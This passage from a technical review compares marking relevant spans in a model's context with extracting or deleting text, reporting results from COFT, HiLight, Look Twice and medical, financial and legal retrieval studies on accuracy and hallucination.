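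Compression mostly reduced accuracy on short texts. The models solved 33.7% of school maths problems when given the full text, 29.7% with the best compression method and 14.9% with the worst. A short problem contains few unnecessary words, so almost any deletion risks removing something the model needs.

How a method shortens the text also affects hallucination. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) measured whether the original context supported the answers. With soft prompts, which replace the text with a small number of learned vectors, the support score fell by 30 points on HotpotQA and by about 50 on QuAC, a set of conversational questions. LLMLingua, which deletes some tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, led to fewer hallucinations.

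Compression can also introduce errors before the answering model receives the text. *EffComp* (2026) used three commercial models to check whether each compressed text followed from its original. On average, the models rated 53% of the summaries written by RECOMP as not fully supported, compared with 34% of those written by CompAct and 25% of the texts extracted by EffComp. These percentages describe the compressed texts, so the rate of hallucination in the final answers could be higher or lower.

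Deletion can change the meaning of a passage, so extracted text can contain claims its source does not support. Suppose a passage reads "*Smokey and the Bandit II* is often wrongly named as the film that introduced the song." Removing "often wrongly" makes the sentence false, although every remaining word comes from the original. Deleting whole sentences avoids this problem but can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. *Relevant but Incomplete* (2026) calls this referential dangling and describes it as a general failure of methods that compress by deletion.

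### The same selections, marked and alone

A fair comparison of marking and extraction has to use the same spans for both. Lv and colleagues did this on FELM, where the model looks for errors in earlier ChatGPT answers. The first two columns of scores show ChatGPT's F1 on world knowledge. The last column shows the average advantage of marking across all three models and three subject areas.

| Unit selected | Marked in the full text | Selection alone | Average advantage of marking |
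|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 81.6 | 69.7 | 8.9 |
| Sentences | 76.8 | 71.1 | 4.0 |
| Paragraphs | 78.6 | 74.2 | 5.0 |

Marking scored higher in all 27 combinations of model, subject area and unit, although the smallest difference was 0.1 points. The published results for selections alone label two models as ChatGPT, but the second is almost certainly GPT-4. Deletion did the most harm when COFT selected single words. A list of names and nouns leaves out what the text says about them, while a sentence or paragraph keeps at least some of it.

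These results favour marking, but they include no score for unmarked text under the same prompt, so it is unclear whether the selected words alone did better or worse than text with no highlighting.

The HiLight experiments include this comparison. The table shows exact match on HotpotQA and, for the shopping data, the share of the 1,000 customers for whom the right product ranked in the top ten.

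| What the answering model received | HotpotQA | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Full text without marks | 0.556 | 42.0% |
| Full text with random marks | 0.521 | 44.3% |
| HiLight's selection alone | 0.525 | 51.1% |
| Sentences from a selector trained for deletion | 0.563 | not tested |
| Sentences from a ready-made reranker | 0.568 | not tested |
| Full text with HiLight's marks | 0.606 | 53.6% |

On HotpotQA, marking HiLight's selection raised the score by 5.0 points compared with the unmarked text, while deleting everything outside that selection lowered it by 3.1 points. The comparison slightly favors marking, because the selector was trained to choose text for marking. The answering model could always see the rest of the context during that training, so the selector didn't need to include every connecting detail.

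Li and colleagues therefore trained another selector in the same way, but gave the answering model only the sentences the selector chose. This raised the score for deletion from 0.525 to 0.563. A reranker with no special training did about as well. When the selector suits the task, deletion can match or slightly beat the unmarked text while giving the model much less text, as it did with Provence. But on HotpotQA, marking was still about 4 points better than either method designed for deletion.

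On the shopping data, however, deletion was clearly better than the unmarked text and achieved almost four fifths of the gain from marking. A customer's history contains many reviews that have little to do with each other or with the next purchase, so deleting them removes a lot of noise and few connections. If one review shows that the customer wants a product with a good grip, the model can use that fact without reading the others.

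### How deletion breaks a chain of facts

Multi-hop questions are harder for extraction because the sentence that connects two facts may look unimportant. One HotpotQA question asks for the 2001 population of the city where Kirton End is located. Without marks, Qwen3-14B answered 341, which is the population of a much smaller place. Here is a simplified version of the context, with an invented last sentence to supply the wrong number:

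> Boston is a port in Lincolnshire. The town had 35,124 residents at the 2001 census. Kirton End is a hamlet in the Boston district. A nearby village had 341 residents at that census.

The model has to find out that Kirton End is in the Boston district and then look up Boston's population. Suppose a selector notices that the question asks for a population and picks the two sentences with population figures. Extraction leaves only this:

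> The town had 35,124 residents at the 2001 census. A nearby village had 341 residents at that census.

Neither sentence mentions Kirton End or Boston. A model might guess 35,124 because the question asks about a city, but the text no longer supports that answer. If the same two sentences were only marked, the model could still read the unmarked third sentence, connect Kirton End to Boston and choose the right number. In the real experiment, HiLight marked both the connection and the population, and the model answered correctly.

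Selectors often miss part of the chain. When Li and colleagues added distractors and limited the selection to four sentences, it included evidence from both necessary passages for 59% of questions at 8,000 tokens and 51% at 32,000. These rates were lower, at 54% and 47%, when the extra text came mainly from the rest of the same Wikipedia articles, which is more likely to resemble the evidence.

If a system had deleted everything else, the answering model would have lost all the evidence from at least one of the two passages in about 41% to 53% of cases. It might still have answered some of these questions from memory, but without support from the supplied text. Choosing more sentences would reduce the problem but make the input longer and add more distractors.

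### What each method costs

Marking does not save tokens. HiLight's tags lengthen the input by less than 1%, so a 10,000-token context grows to at most about 10,100 tokens. Extracting 15% of that context instead would leave only 1,500 tokens to send. If the model charges by the token, this would cut the cost of the context by 85%, before counting the cost of the selector.

Both designs have to run the selector on the full text. In the HiLight experiments, the 4-billion-parameter selector averaged 0.23 seconds on contexts of about 2,000 tokens and 2.35 seconds on contexts of 32,000, while its extra memory use grew from 0.8 to 17.2 gigabytes. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that compression methods took between 0.07 and 2.4 seconds per prompt, and that the slowest method rewrote the text. A slow selector can cancel out the time saved by a shorter input, especially if the answering model spends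 most of its time writing.

The case for deletion gets stronger as contexts get longer. Marking the text raised HotpotQA exact match by 5.0 points at about 2,000 tokens but by only 2.0 points at 32,000, while the number of tokens that deletion could save grew 16-fold. Li and colleagues did not test whether deletion stays accurate at the longer lengths. The selector had difficulty finding both pieces of evidence, which suggests that accuracy might fall on multi-hop questions.

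Marking also adds processing when users ask several questions about the same document. A system can process an unmarked document once and reuse the result for each new question. Marks that depend on the question change the text, so the system has to process at least part of the document again. Li and colleagues measured only single questions, and acknowledge that reusing this work across a conversation would need further engineering. Extraction also produces a different text for each question, but it leaves the answering model much less text to process.

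## Paragraphs, sentences or words

Selectors differ in the size of the unit they pick. If the system deletes everything else, single words do worst, because a list of names leaves out the facts that connect them. Marking deletes nothing, so the unit size only affects which text stands out and how much.

### One passage at three sizes

Suppose a user asks which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the context has two short paragraphs. With single words and phrases marked, it might look like this:

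> \*\*On the Road Again\*\* is about life on tour. The executive producer of \*\*Honeysuckle Rose\*\* asked \*\*Willie Nelson\*\* to write it for the film's soundtrack. Many fans wrongly name *Smokey and the Bandit II* as the film that introduced the song.
>
> Nelson grew up in Abbott, Texas. He wrote his first songs as a child.

With one sentence marked:

> "On the Road Again" is about life on tour. \*\*The executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* asked Willie Nelson to write it for the film's soundtrack.\*\* Many fans wrongly name *Smokey and the Bandit II* as the film that introduced the song.
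>
> Nelson grew up in Abbott, Texas. He wrote his first songs as a child.

With one paragraph marked:

> \*\*"On the Road Again" is about life on tour. The executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* asked Willie Nelson to write it for the film's soundtrack. Many fans wrongly name *Smokey and the Bandit II* as the film that introduced the song.\*\*
>
> Nelson grew up in Abbott, Texas. He wrote his first songs as a child.

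The word marks are precise, covering only 8 of the 55 words, and one of the marked names is the answer. But they do not show how the film and the song are related, so the model has to work that out from the unmarked words in between.

The marked sentence is 16 words long and makes the whole claim, except that "it" refers to a song named in the previous sentence. The marked paragraph is 41 words long and includes the song's title, but it also draws attention to *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the kind of similar text that misleads models most.

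A selector can reduce the pronoun problem by judging neighbouring sentences together. Chirkova and colleagues point out that DSLR, a 2024 method that scores each sentence separately, cannot keep connected sentences together. Provence reads the whole passage at once, so it could select the first two sentences as a pair.

A system can also rewrite the documents in advance as propositions, short statements that each make one claim and make sense alone. For example, "Willie Nelson wrote 'On the Road Again' for the film *Honeysuckle Rose*" has no pronoun to resolve. But this statement does not appear in the original text, so the system cannot mark it there. Propositions therefore suit extraction better than marking. The rewriting may also introduce errors.

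### COFT's scores by size

Lv and colleagues give two reasons for offering several highlight sizes in COFT. If a text repeats the same few names many times, marking those names gives the model little information. Some questions also depend on a whole paragraph. The running times for the three sizes are nearly identical.

The sizes were compared only on FELM, where the model looks for errors in existing ChatGPT answers. In the question-answering and reading tests, only words and phrases were marked. The table shows F1 on FELM. The last column is for a mixed version, which starts with words and extends some marks to whole sentences or paragraphs.

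| Model and subject area | Paragraphs | Sentences | Words | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B, world knowledge | 69.3 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 71.2 |
| Vicuna-33B, science and technology | 67.9 | 68.7 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| Vicuna-33B, writing and recommendation | 70.4 | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| ChatGPT, world knowledge | 78.6 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| ChatGPT, science and technology | 83.9 | 74.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
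| ChatGPT, writing and recommendation | 77.5 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4, world knowledge | 83.1 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, science and technology | 89.9 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4, writing and recommendation | 91.8 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 92.1 |

Among the three single sizes, words did best in six of the nine rows and paragraphs in the other three. Sentences came last in seven rows. On average, paragraphs scored 79.2, words 78.8 and sentences 74.1.

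The best size of mark for GPT-4 in each subject depended on the scorer, the small model that measures how surprising each name is. With Llama 7B as the scorer, which produced the scores above, GPT-4 did best with word marks in world knowledge and paragraph marks in the other two areas. When Lv and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, large or XL instead, the pattern reversed, even though the questions and the answering model were the same. The results are therefore a poor guide to which size suits which subject.

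Lv and colleagues also ran all three sizes with a wider search of the knowledge graph. This brings the total to 51 comparisons, excluding one set of scores that looks like a copying error. Words did best in 24, paragraphs in 24 and sentences in 2, and words and paragraphs tied in the remaining one. These comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same questions, but they give no reason to prefer words to paragraphs or the reverse.

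The poor results for sentences are more consistent, and Lv and colleagues do not explain them. One possible reason is that sentence marks reach fewer parts of the text. In the published examples, COFT marks a selected name wherever it occurs, so a few names can mark parts of many sentences. A marked paragraph also covers several sentences. When COFT marks only a few sentences, one ranking error can leave the key sentence unmarked.

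COFT's way of ranking larger units may also matter. It scores a sentence or paragraph by adding up the weights of the names and nouns inside it. This tends to favour longer paragraphs. A paragraph of six sentences that each score 0.5 totals 3 and ranks above a one-sentence paragraph that scores 2, even if the short paragraph contains the answer.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of unit size, because marking larger units highlights more text. COFT marks the same share of units whatever their size. If that share is 30%, it marks three out of ten names, which might be six words, or three out of ten sentences, which might be 60 words. The reference texts in writing and recommendation average 142 words, so some may have just one or two paragraphs, and marking one would highlight most or all of the text.

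In Lv and colleagues' tests with random marks, larger units made selection mistakes less harmful for only one of three models, even though a badly chosen paragraph can still happen to contain the evidence. Averaged over the three subject areas, Vicuna scored 55.1 with random paragraphs and 39.5 with random words, but ChatGPT scored 48.8 and 52.3, and GPT-4 scored 65.0 and 67.6. Which text was marked made a much larger difference than the size of the units. Across all three models, COFT's choices beat random ones by an average of 22.9 points for paragraphs, 21.5 for sentences and 25.7 for words.

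### Mixing the sizes

The mixed version varies the unit size within a text. Lv and colleagues reason that some paragraphs are too short to need marking as a whole, while others are too long for word marks. COFT first marks words and phrases. If the marks cover more than a third of the words in a sentence, it marks the whole sentence. If it has then marked more than a third of the sentences in a paragraph, it marks the whole paragraph.

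The passage about the song shows how this works. The first sentence has nine words, and the marked title takes up four of them, or 44%, so COFT extends the marks to the whole sentence. The second sentence has 16 words, and its two marked names also take up four, or 25%, so only the names stay marked. One of the paragraph's three sentences is now fully marked, which is exactly a third and not more, so COFT does not mark the paragraph:

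> \*\*"On the Road Again" is about life on tour.\*\* The executive producer of \*\*Honeysuckle Rose\*\* asked \*\*Willie Nelson\*\* to write it for the film's soundtrack. Many fans wrongly name *Smokey and the Bandit II* as the film that introduced the song.

Here the rule puts the most emphasis on a sentence that does not help answer the question. It favours short sentences, because one name takes up a larger share of them.

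Even so, the mixed version had the highest F1 in seven of the table's nine rows. On average, it scored 1.3 points more than the best single size in the same row. GPT-4 reached 89.7 in world knowledge, 90.0 in science and technology, and 92.1 in writing and recommendation.

The average gain over word marks alone was 3.9 points. About three quarters of that gain came from the three rows in which paragraph marks had scored higher than word marks. In GPT-4's science and technology row, for example, the score rose from 77.9 with words to 90.0, almost the same as the 89.9 with paragraphs. One would expect this if the rule often turned word marks into paragraph marks in those cases.

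But the rule may not apply often enough to do this. Lv and colleagues published three examples of texts with word marks, one for each type of task. The most heavily marked sentence in them, about the heights of Lincoln and Madison, has marks on 6 of its 27 words, or 22%. No sentence reaches a third, so the mixed version would leave all three examples unchanged. Other texts may have denser marks, but if they don't, a gain of 12 points is hard to explain. The FELM scores are also noisy, so some of the gain may be chance.

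### Passages and sentences with the same selector

*Look Twice* compares span sizes more cleanly, because its selector scores sentences directly and the scores stay the same while the markings change. The model receives a photo, a question about something in it, and three retrieved Wikipedia documents. Like SelfElicit, the method scores sentences by the model's own attention and marks those scoring more than half the top score.

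The full method combines marking with extraction. As well as marking the highest-scoring sentences, it deletes those that score less than a sixth of the top score and keeps the rest unmarked. For example, if four sentences score 12, 7, 4 and 1, it marks the first two, keeps the third unmarked and deletes the fourth.

The researchers tested several versions on two sets of questions about images, Encyclopedic-VQA (5,750 questions) and InfoSeek (about 71,000). The table shows accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images. Only the treatment of the text changed between rows, while the photo stayed the same.

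| Treatment of the retrieved text | Encyclopedic-VQA, 3B | Encyclopedic-VQA, 7B | InfoSeek, 3B | InfoSeek, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 28.0 | 30.2 | 22.4 | 24.5 |
| Everything marked | 28.2 | 30.1 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
| Whole passages marked | 28.8 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Selected sentences marked | 29.1 | 31.4 | 24.2 | 25.1 |
| Only the selected sentences kept | 28.5 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
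| Full method | 29.1 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.4 |

Marking everything made almost no difference in three of the four columns, so the markers themselves have little effect. Marking sentences worked better than marking the passages that contain them on Encyclopedic-VQA, by 0.3 and 1.4 points, but worse on InfoSeek, by 0.2 and 0.9 points. The averages over the four columns are almost equal, at 27.5 for sentences and 27.3 for passages, although the researchers conclude that marking sentences generally works better.

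Sentences therefore do reasonably well when the selector scores them directly, which suggests that their poor results in COFT come at least partly from the way COFT ranks them. The tests are too different to be sure, since the model finds errors in text in one and answers questions about photos in the other.

Deletion mattered more than unit size on InfoSeek. Marking the selected sentences raised the smaller model's accuracy by 1.8 points, and also deleting the weakest sentences added 5.3 more. For the larger model, the gains were 0.6 and 4.3 points. On Encyclopedic-VQA, the deletions added nothing for the smaller model and 0.7 points for the larger one.

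The InfoSeek gain seems to come mostly from shortening the text rather than from choosing the right sentences. In a separate test, the researchers kept only the first 30% of the retrieved text. Both models scored 28.4 on InfoSeek, within about a point of the full method. On Encyclopedic-VQA, the same cut lowered accuracy to 23.0 and 25.8, well below the scores for the full text. Wikipedia articles usually open with basic facts, and InfoSeek's questions may ask for such facts more often than Encyclopedic-VQA's do.

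However, deleting too much also reduced accuracy on InfoSeek. The two models scored about 3 points lower when the system kept only the selected sentences than with the full method, which also keeps sentences with middling scores. A good compromise may be to delete only the clearly irrelevant sentences and mark the most relevant of those that remain.

The researchers also ran the full method on ten models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, this time cropping the photo to the relevant region. Average accuracy over four sets of questions rose by 3.1 to 12.5 points, depending on the model. In the two models where they tested the parts separately, the text changes accounted for about nine tenths of the gain. These changes include the deletions, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the marks. The figures also measure accuracy, not hallucination.

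In Li and colleagues' HiLight experiments on HotpotQA, which model selected the text to highlight mattered more than whether the highlights were sentences or shorter spans. Highlighting whole sentences worked slightly better than highlighting HiLight's shorter spans when GPT-5 mini chose the sentences, but worse when a small trained model chose them.

### How much to highlight

A selector that can highlight only a little text may have to leave out some of the evidence. If it can highlight a lot, it can mark all the evidence, but it will also mark distractors, and the evidence will stand out less. Highlighting the whole text gives the model no information about where to look.

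Between these extremes, the exact budget seems to matter little. Li and colleagues varied HiLight's budget when predicting a shopper's next purchase. Marks improved the ranking even when the budget was 10% of the tokens or less. The gains were broadly stable between 10% and 30%, with a slight peak near 25%. They suggest that marking more may reduce the contrast between the evidence and the distractors.

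The HiLight paper does not report the same test for question answering, where it sets the budget at 15%. The best budget may be lower for question answering, because the answer to a factual question often depends on one or two sentences, while a customer's preferences can show up in many reviews. In a 1,000-token context, a 15% budget covers about six 25-token sentences. HiLight always uses its whole budget, so if only two of those sentences contain evidence, it will also mark a lot of other text.

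The length of each marked span also had little effect on the shopping task. HiLight joins selected tokens into one span if the gap between them is within a set maximum, so a larger maximum produces longer spans. Li and colleagues tried maximums from 4 to 16 tokens. The right product ranked in the top ten for 50% to 54% of the 1,000 customers whose list included it, compared with 42% without marks. The default maximum of 10 tokens did best, but the scores showed no clear trend on either side of it.

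*Look Twice* marks every sentence that scores high enough relative to the top-scoring one, so the amount of marked text is not fixed. The researchers tried three thresholds for this relative score with the 3-billion-parameter model on a separate set of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. The middle column shows how often at least one marked sentence came from the document with the answer, counting only questions for which the search had found that document.

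| Threshold, as a share of the top score | Sentences marked, on average | At least one from the right document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.9 | 94% | 32.1% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 78% | 32.6% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 60% | 31.4% |

Marking two sentences worked best, but only by about a point. With the strictest threshold, the marks missed the right document completely in 40% of these cases, yet accuracy hardly fell. The model could still read any unmarked sentences that the system had not deleted, so a misplaced mark did not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

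The deletion threshold had a similarly small effect. Accuracy was 31.9% when the system deleted 67% of the text, 32.6% at 70% and 31.6% at 74%.

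## Results across model families and subject areas

Most experiments so far have used small or medium-sized open models and general-knowledge questions. A firm that uses a stronger model, or works with contracts or patient records, needs to know whether the gains carry over.

### One selector, many answering models

HiLight's selector learns from the right and wrong answers of one model, Qwen3-14B, so its highlights could suit only that model. To check this, Li and colleagues used the trained selector with other answering models, without further training. The selector only inserts tags into plain text, so any model can read the result.

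The first experiments tested five open models on the shopping task. The table shows relative gains in hit rate (how often the right product reached the top ten) and NDCG over unmarked text. In self-marking, the answering model marks the text before ranking the products.

| Answering model | Hit rate, self-marking | Hit rate, HiLight | NDCG, HiLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +3.1% | +13.1% | +8.5% |
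| Qwen3-8B | +3.8% | +13.7% | +12.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.1% | +8.8% | +21.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +7.9% | +15.8% | +31.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | +6.5% | +19.2% | +27.4% |

HiLight helped all five models, and the 95% confidence intervals for its gains all exclude zero. The hit rate for Qwen3-14B rose by 27.5%, more than for any of the five, so the selector may have learned some patterns that suit Qwen3-14B specifically. But Gemma-3-27B gained more than Qwen3-14B on NDCG, so most of what the selector learned seems to apply across models.

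Gains did not consistently shrink with model size. Qwen3-32B had the smallest gain in hit rate, but its NDCG rose more than that of the two smaller Qwen models. Llama-3-70B, the largest of the five models, had the biggest gain in hit rate, though it is also the oldest.

Li and colleagues then tested six configurations of closed models on HotpotQA: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Exact match and F1 rose in all six. Exact match rose by 17.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 1.7% for GPT-5 mini, from 64.6 to 65.7. Within each family, the stronger models gained less.

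Haiku's relative gain is about twice the 9.0% that Qwen3-14B achieved, even though the selector trained with Qwen3-14B. Some of the gain may come from marks encouraging a model to copy phrases directly from the text, which makes its wording more likely to score as an exact match.

### Why stronger models gain less

A model that makes fewer errors has less to gain from marks, but this only partly explains why GPT-5 mini gained less than Qwen3-14B, because marks also removed a smaller share of its errors. On HotpotQA, marks removed 11% of Qwen3-14B's errors (5.0 of 44.4 points) and 3% of GPT-5 mini's (1.1 of 35.4). On the shopping task, they removed 20% of Qwen3-14B's misses and about 2% of GPT-5 mini's. The errors that a strong model still makes must therefore be harder to fix with marks.

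Li and colleagues suggest that stronger models already find more of the evidence on their own. Their remaining errors would then be mistakes in combining facts, or answers that differ from the reference only in wording. Without marks, GPT-5 mini had an F1 of 80.9 on HotpotQA and an exact match of 64.6, so many of the answers that failed exact match were at least partly right. The selector is also a much smaller model than GPT-5 mini and is probably worse at finding the evidence.

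The size of the effect in the strongest models is uncertain. Of the six closed configurations, Li and colleagues give confidence intervals only for GPT-5 mini, whose true gain in exact match could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.1%. If GPT-5 gained less than GPT-5 mini, as the family pattern implies, its gain might be indistinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is also unconfirmed, because small differences between two models could be chance, though Haiku's gain is probably too large to be chance.

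*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) supports the pattern with a different kind of experiment, which removed irrelevant text from long inputs while keeping every fact needed for the answer. This is extraction with a perfect selector, so it shows roughly how much a model could gain from having distractors removed. One test, BABILong, hides simple statements about who went where and who picked up what in passages from old books. The table shows exact match on 240 questions for the full text and for two ways of cutting it to a quarter of its length.

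| Model | Full text | Only filler removed | Middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 30.8 |

Removing the filler raised the two weaker models' scores by 8 and 10 points but did not significantly change the scores of the two stronger ones. Arjmandi describes both stronger models as at their ceiling. That fits GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.7 still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong with most of the filler gone. Its remaining errors are probably errors in reasoning about the facts, which highlighting would not fix. Removing the middle of the text without regard to content hurt all four models badly because it usually deleted the facts too.

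Text from old books is easy to ignore, however, because it looks nothing like the statements about who went where. The results do not show that GPT-5.5 can ignore a passage that resembles the answer, the kind of distractor that greatly lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on one test in *Lost in the Noise*.

Even perfect selection did not always help. In another of Arjmandi's tests, a model had to reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation in which the user had made the same request several times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower when Arjmandi kept every relevant request and reply but removed the other exchanges, which marking would have left in place. The test had only 50 conversations, but the drop was statistically significant.

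Distractors still matter for some newer systems. In *UNREAL* (2026), a single model both searches for passages and reads them. On LOFT, a long-context benchmark, it did better with selected passages than with the full context at every selection size tried. On the NoLiMa benchmark, distractors found by search lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as more were added.

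The evidence therefore supports highlighting mainly for small or cheap models. For the strongest models, gaining a point or so on ordinary multi-hop questions may not justify running a selector, unless the context contains a lot of text that closely resembles the answer.

### Moving to new questions and medical abstracts

A selector transfers less well to a new task than to a new model. Li and colleagues took a selector trained on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions and used it unchanged on SQuAD 2.0, where each question concerns a single passage. Exact match rose by 3.6% and F1 by 4.6%, compared with 12.8% and 11.4% for a selector trained on SQuAD itself. Both datasets use Wikipedia text, so this tests a change in question type. The gains could be smaller still on contracts or medical notes.

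The HiLight experiments include one specialised subject, biomedicine. The dataset, PubMedQA, consists of yes-or-no questions about the findings of biomedical papers, with each paper's abstract as context. One example question is whether wastewater treatment plants release large amounts of a certain antibiotic-resistant bacterium. Qwen3-14B answered "no" when given the unmarked abstract, but correctly answered "yes" when the study's findings about wastewater were marked.

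With a selector trained on PubMedQA, accuracy on 1,000 questions rose from 0.921 to 0.940. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" and so gives the rarer answer equal weight, rose from 0.776 to 0.821.

Macro F1 is more useful than accuracy here because most of the answers are "yes". The two scores imply that the model correctly answered "yes" about 878 times when spans were marked, so a program that always answered "yes" would be right at least 88% of the time, but its macro F1 would be below 0.5. HiLight raised both accuracy and macro F1, while the five methods for rewording the prompt all raised accuracy slightly, to at most 0.930, but lowered macro F1.

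Li and colleagues conclude that marks help most when evidence is sparse and there are many distractors, as in the shopping histories. They base this on relative gains of 27.5% in the shopping hit rate and 2.1% in PubMedQA accuracy. However, PubMedQA accuracy started at 92.1%, so its relative gain couldn't exceed 8.6%. The table therefore shows the share of errors that marks removed.

| Task | Without marks | With HiLight | Errors removed |
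|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (accuracy) | 92.1% | 94.0% | 24% |
| Shopping (hit rate) | 42.0% | 53.6% | 20% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (exact match) | 58.6% | 66.1% | 18% |
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 55.6% | 60.6% | 11% |

By this measure, highlighting helped as much on the short medical abstracts as on the long shopping histories. It helped least on HotpotQA, perhaps because finding two facts does not ensure that the model combines them correctly. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this ranking is only suggestive, but it gives little support to the idea that sparse evidence matters most.

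PubMedQA results are also weak evidence about hallucination in medical advice. A wrong "yes" is a false statement, but a one-word answer can't contain an invented dose or side effect.

### Medical answers judged by experts

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had eighteen medical experts assess full written answers by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of a US medical exam. Each model answered every question with and without retrieved passages. The researchers listed the facts that an adequate answer to each question must contain, and the experts checked whether the passages and the answers contained them.

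Retrieval made the answers slightly less factual. Experts judged 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62.0% with it, while Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Only 21.8% of the 16 top-ranked passages contained a needed fact, and for 31% of questions none did. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

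The models also left many relevant passages uncited. The search found about 3.5 relevant passages per question on average, of which GPT-4o cited 48.5% and Llama 27.4%. When GPT-4o cited a passage with a needed fact, its answers included the fact 66.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the same facts without retrieval. When the search found such a passage but GPT-4o did not cite it, its answers included the fact only 58.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% without retrieval. Highlighting is meant to keep models from overlooking such passages, but the passages together covered only 40.7% of the needed facts, and highlighting could not have supplied the rest.

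Kim and colleagues did not mark the text but trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages, a form of extraction that keeps or drops whole passages. They also improved the search by having the model first write out its reasoning about the case. They then tested both changes together on new questions.

In 45 published clinical cases, the experts judged 91.1% of Llama's statements factual with both changes, 87.4% with ordinary retrieval and 88.8% without retrieval. These ratings measure false statements directly, but the difference between the first two figures could be due to chance (P = 0.15). Much of any improvement may also come from the better search. Kim and colleagues tested the two changes separately only on medical question sets, where each improved accuracy.

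The filter's F1 against the experts' judgements was only 0.62, and 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited in the new cases were still irrelevant.

The researchers also measured the accuracy of nine models on 2,374 medical questions. With both changes, every model scored 0.4 to 4.5 points higher than with ordinary retrieval. But the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better than without retrieval. For a strong model, the main benefit was that bad passages did less harm. On the published clinical cases, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 5.0 points lower with ordinary retrieval than with none, and the two changes reduced that loss to 1.0 point.

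Strong models may still need retrieval in medicine. Most of these benchmark questions concern established medical knowledge, which GPT-5.4 probably learned in training. No model has learned a particular patient's record or a hospital's own protocols, and Kim and colleagues point out that such material is rare in the benchmarks. Answers to questions about it depend entirely on the supplied text, so selecting the right part may matter more.

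### Sparse evidence, joined facts and exceptions

Research on law and finance shows more about how the text of a subject affects highlighting than about how much hallucination highlighting prevents. One important feature is how little of the text is relevant to the question. *Halo* (2026), a system for questions about long documents, gives the example of finding a company's diluted earnings per share for two years and calculating the difference. Keeping only the tables would reduce the text from 200,000 tokens to 50,000, and further narrowing would leave about 30,000. The savings in tokens alone make extraction attractive.

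Answering questions from patient records can also require selecting individual sentences. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a competition entry for this task, scores each sentence because standard retrieval works with whole passages or documents. A selector that judges sentences in context, like Provence or HiLight, suits this task.

Highlighting a small unit is risky when the answer depends on a neighbouring word. In the *Halo* example, the document also gives basic earnings per share, a different figure. A selector that marks every mention of "earnings per share" would highlight both. The right number depends on the word "diluted" and on the year at the top of its column.

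Finance often requires joining facts in this way. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) builds test documents that spread the evidence over paragraphs, tables, captions and notes. For instance, a table might give revenue as 412 while a note explains that the figures are in millions and exclude a subsidiary. Extracting only the table cell would leave out the units and the exclusion.

*FinGround* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, tries to keep such connections when it searches for tables. It compares the question with both the cells and the column headers:

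similarity = 0.6 × (similarity to cell) + 0.4 × (similarity to header).

It also stores the row and column structure with each piece of text. A selector for financial documents could do the same and treat a cell and its headers as one span.

In law, the missing connection may be which document the text came from. Many contracts contain nearly identical clauses, so a clause may look right but come from the wrong contract. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) adds a short summary of the whole document to each piece of text before searching, which greatly reduced the number of pieces retrieved from the wrong document. An extraction system could keep a contract's title and parties with every selected clause, much as Provence always keeps a passage's first line.

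Exceptions and qualifications create a different problem, because leaving one out can reverse the answer. Suppose a user asks whether a patient with kidney disease can take a certain drug, and the context reads:

> The drug is a suitable first treatment for adults with high blood pressure. It lowers the risk of stroke. Patients with severe renal impairment should not take it.

A selector that looks for the drug and its approved use might choose only the first sentence. Extraction would then remove the warning, and the model could answer "yes" with apparent support from the text. Marking would keep the warning but draw attention away from it. A better selector would match "renal impairment" to kidney disease and choose the third sentence as well.

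*Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that practical medical questions often involve contraindications or need wording that depends on the patient's condition. Its method therefore includes each claim in the answer only if the evidence for that claim is good enough. Kim and colleagues warn that leaving out a contraindication can cause harm even if the rest of the answer is correct, and that readers may not notice the omission. A test that counts only false or unsupported statements would also miss it.

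Legal and policy texts contain many similar conditions. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a system for answering questions about the rules that govern AI, keeps its evidence as whole source passages, partly because reducing text to short links between entities can lose qualifications. *AI-Voyager* also notes that lawmakers amend and reintroduce bills, so a system has to track which version each passage comes from. An accurate highlight on an old version could still lead to a false statement about current law.

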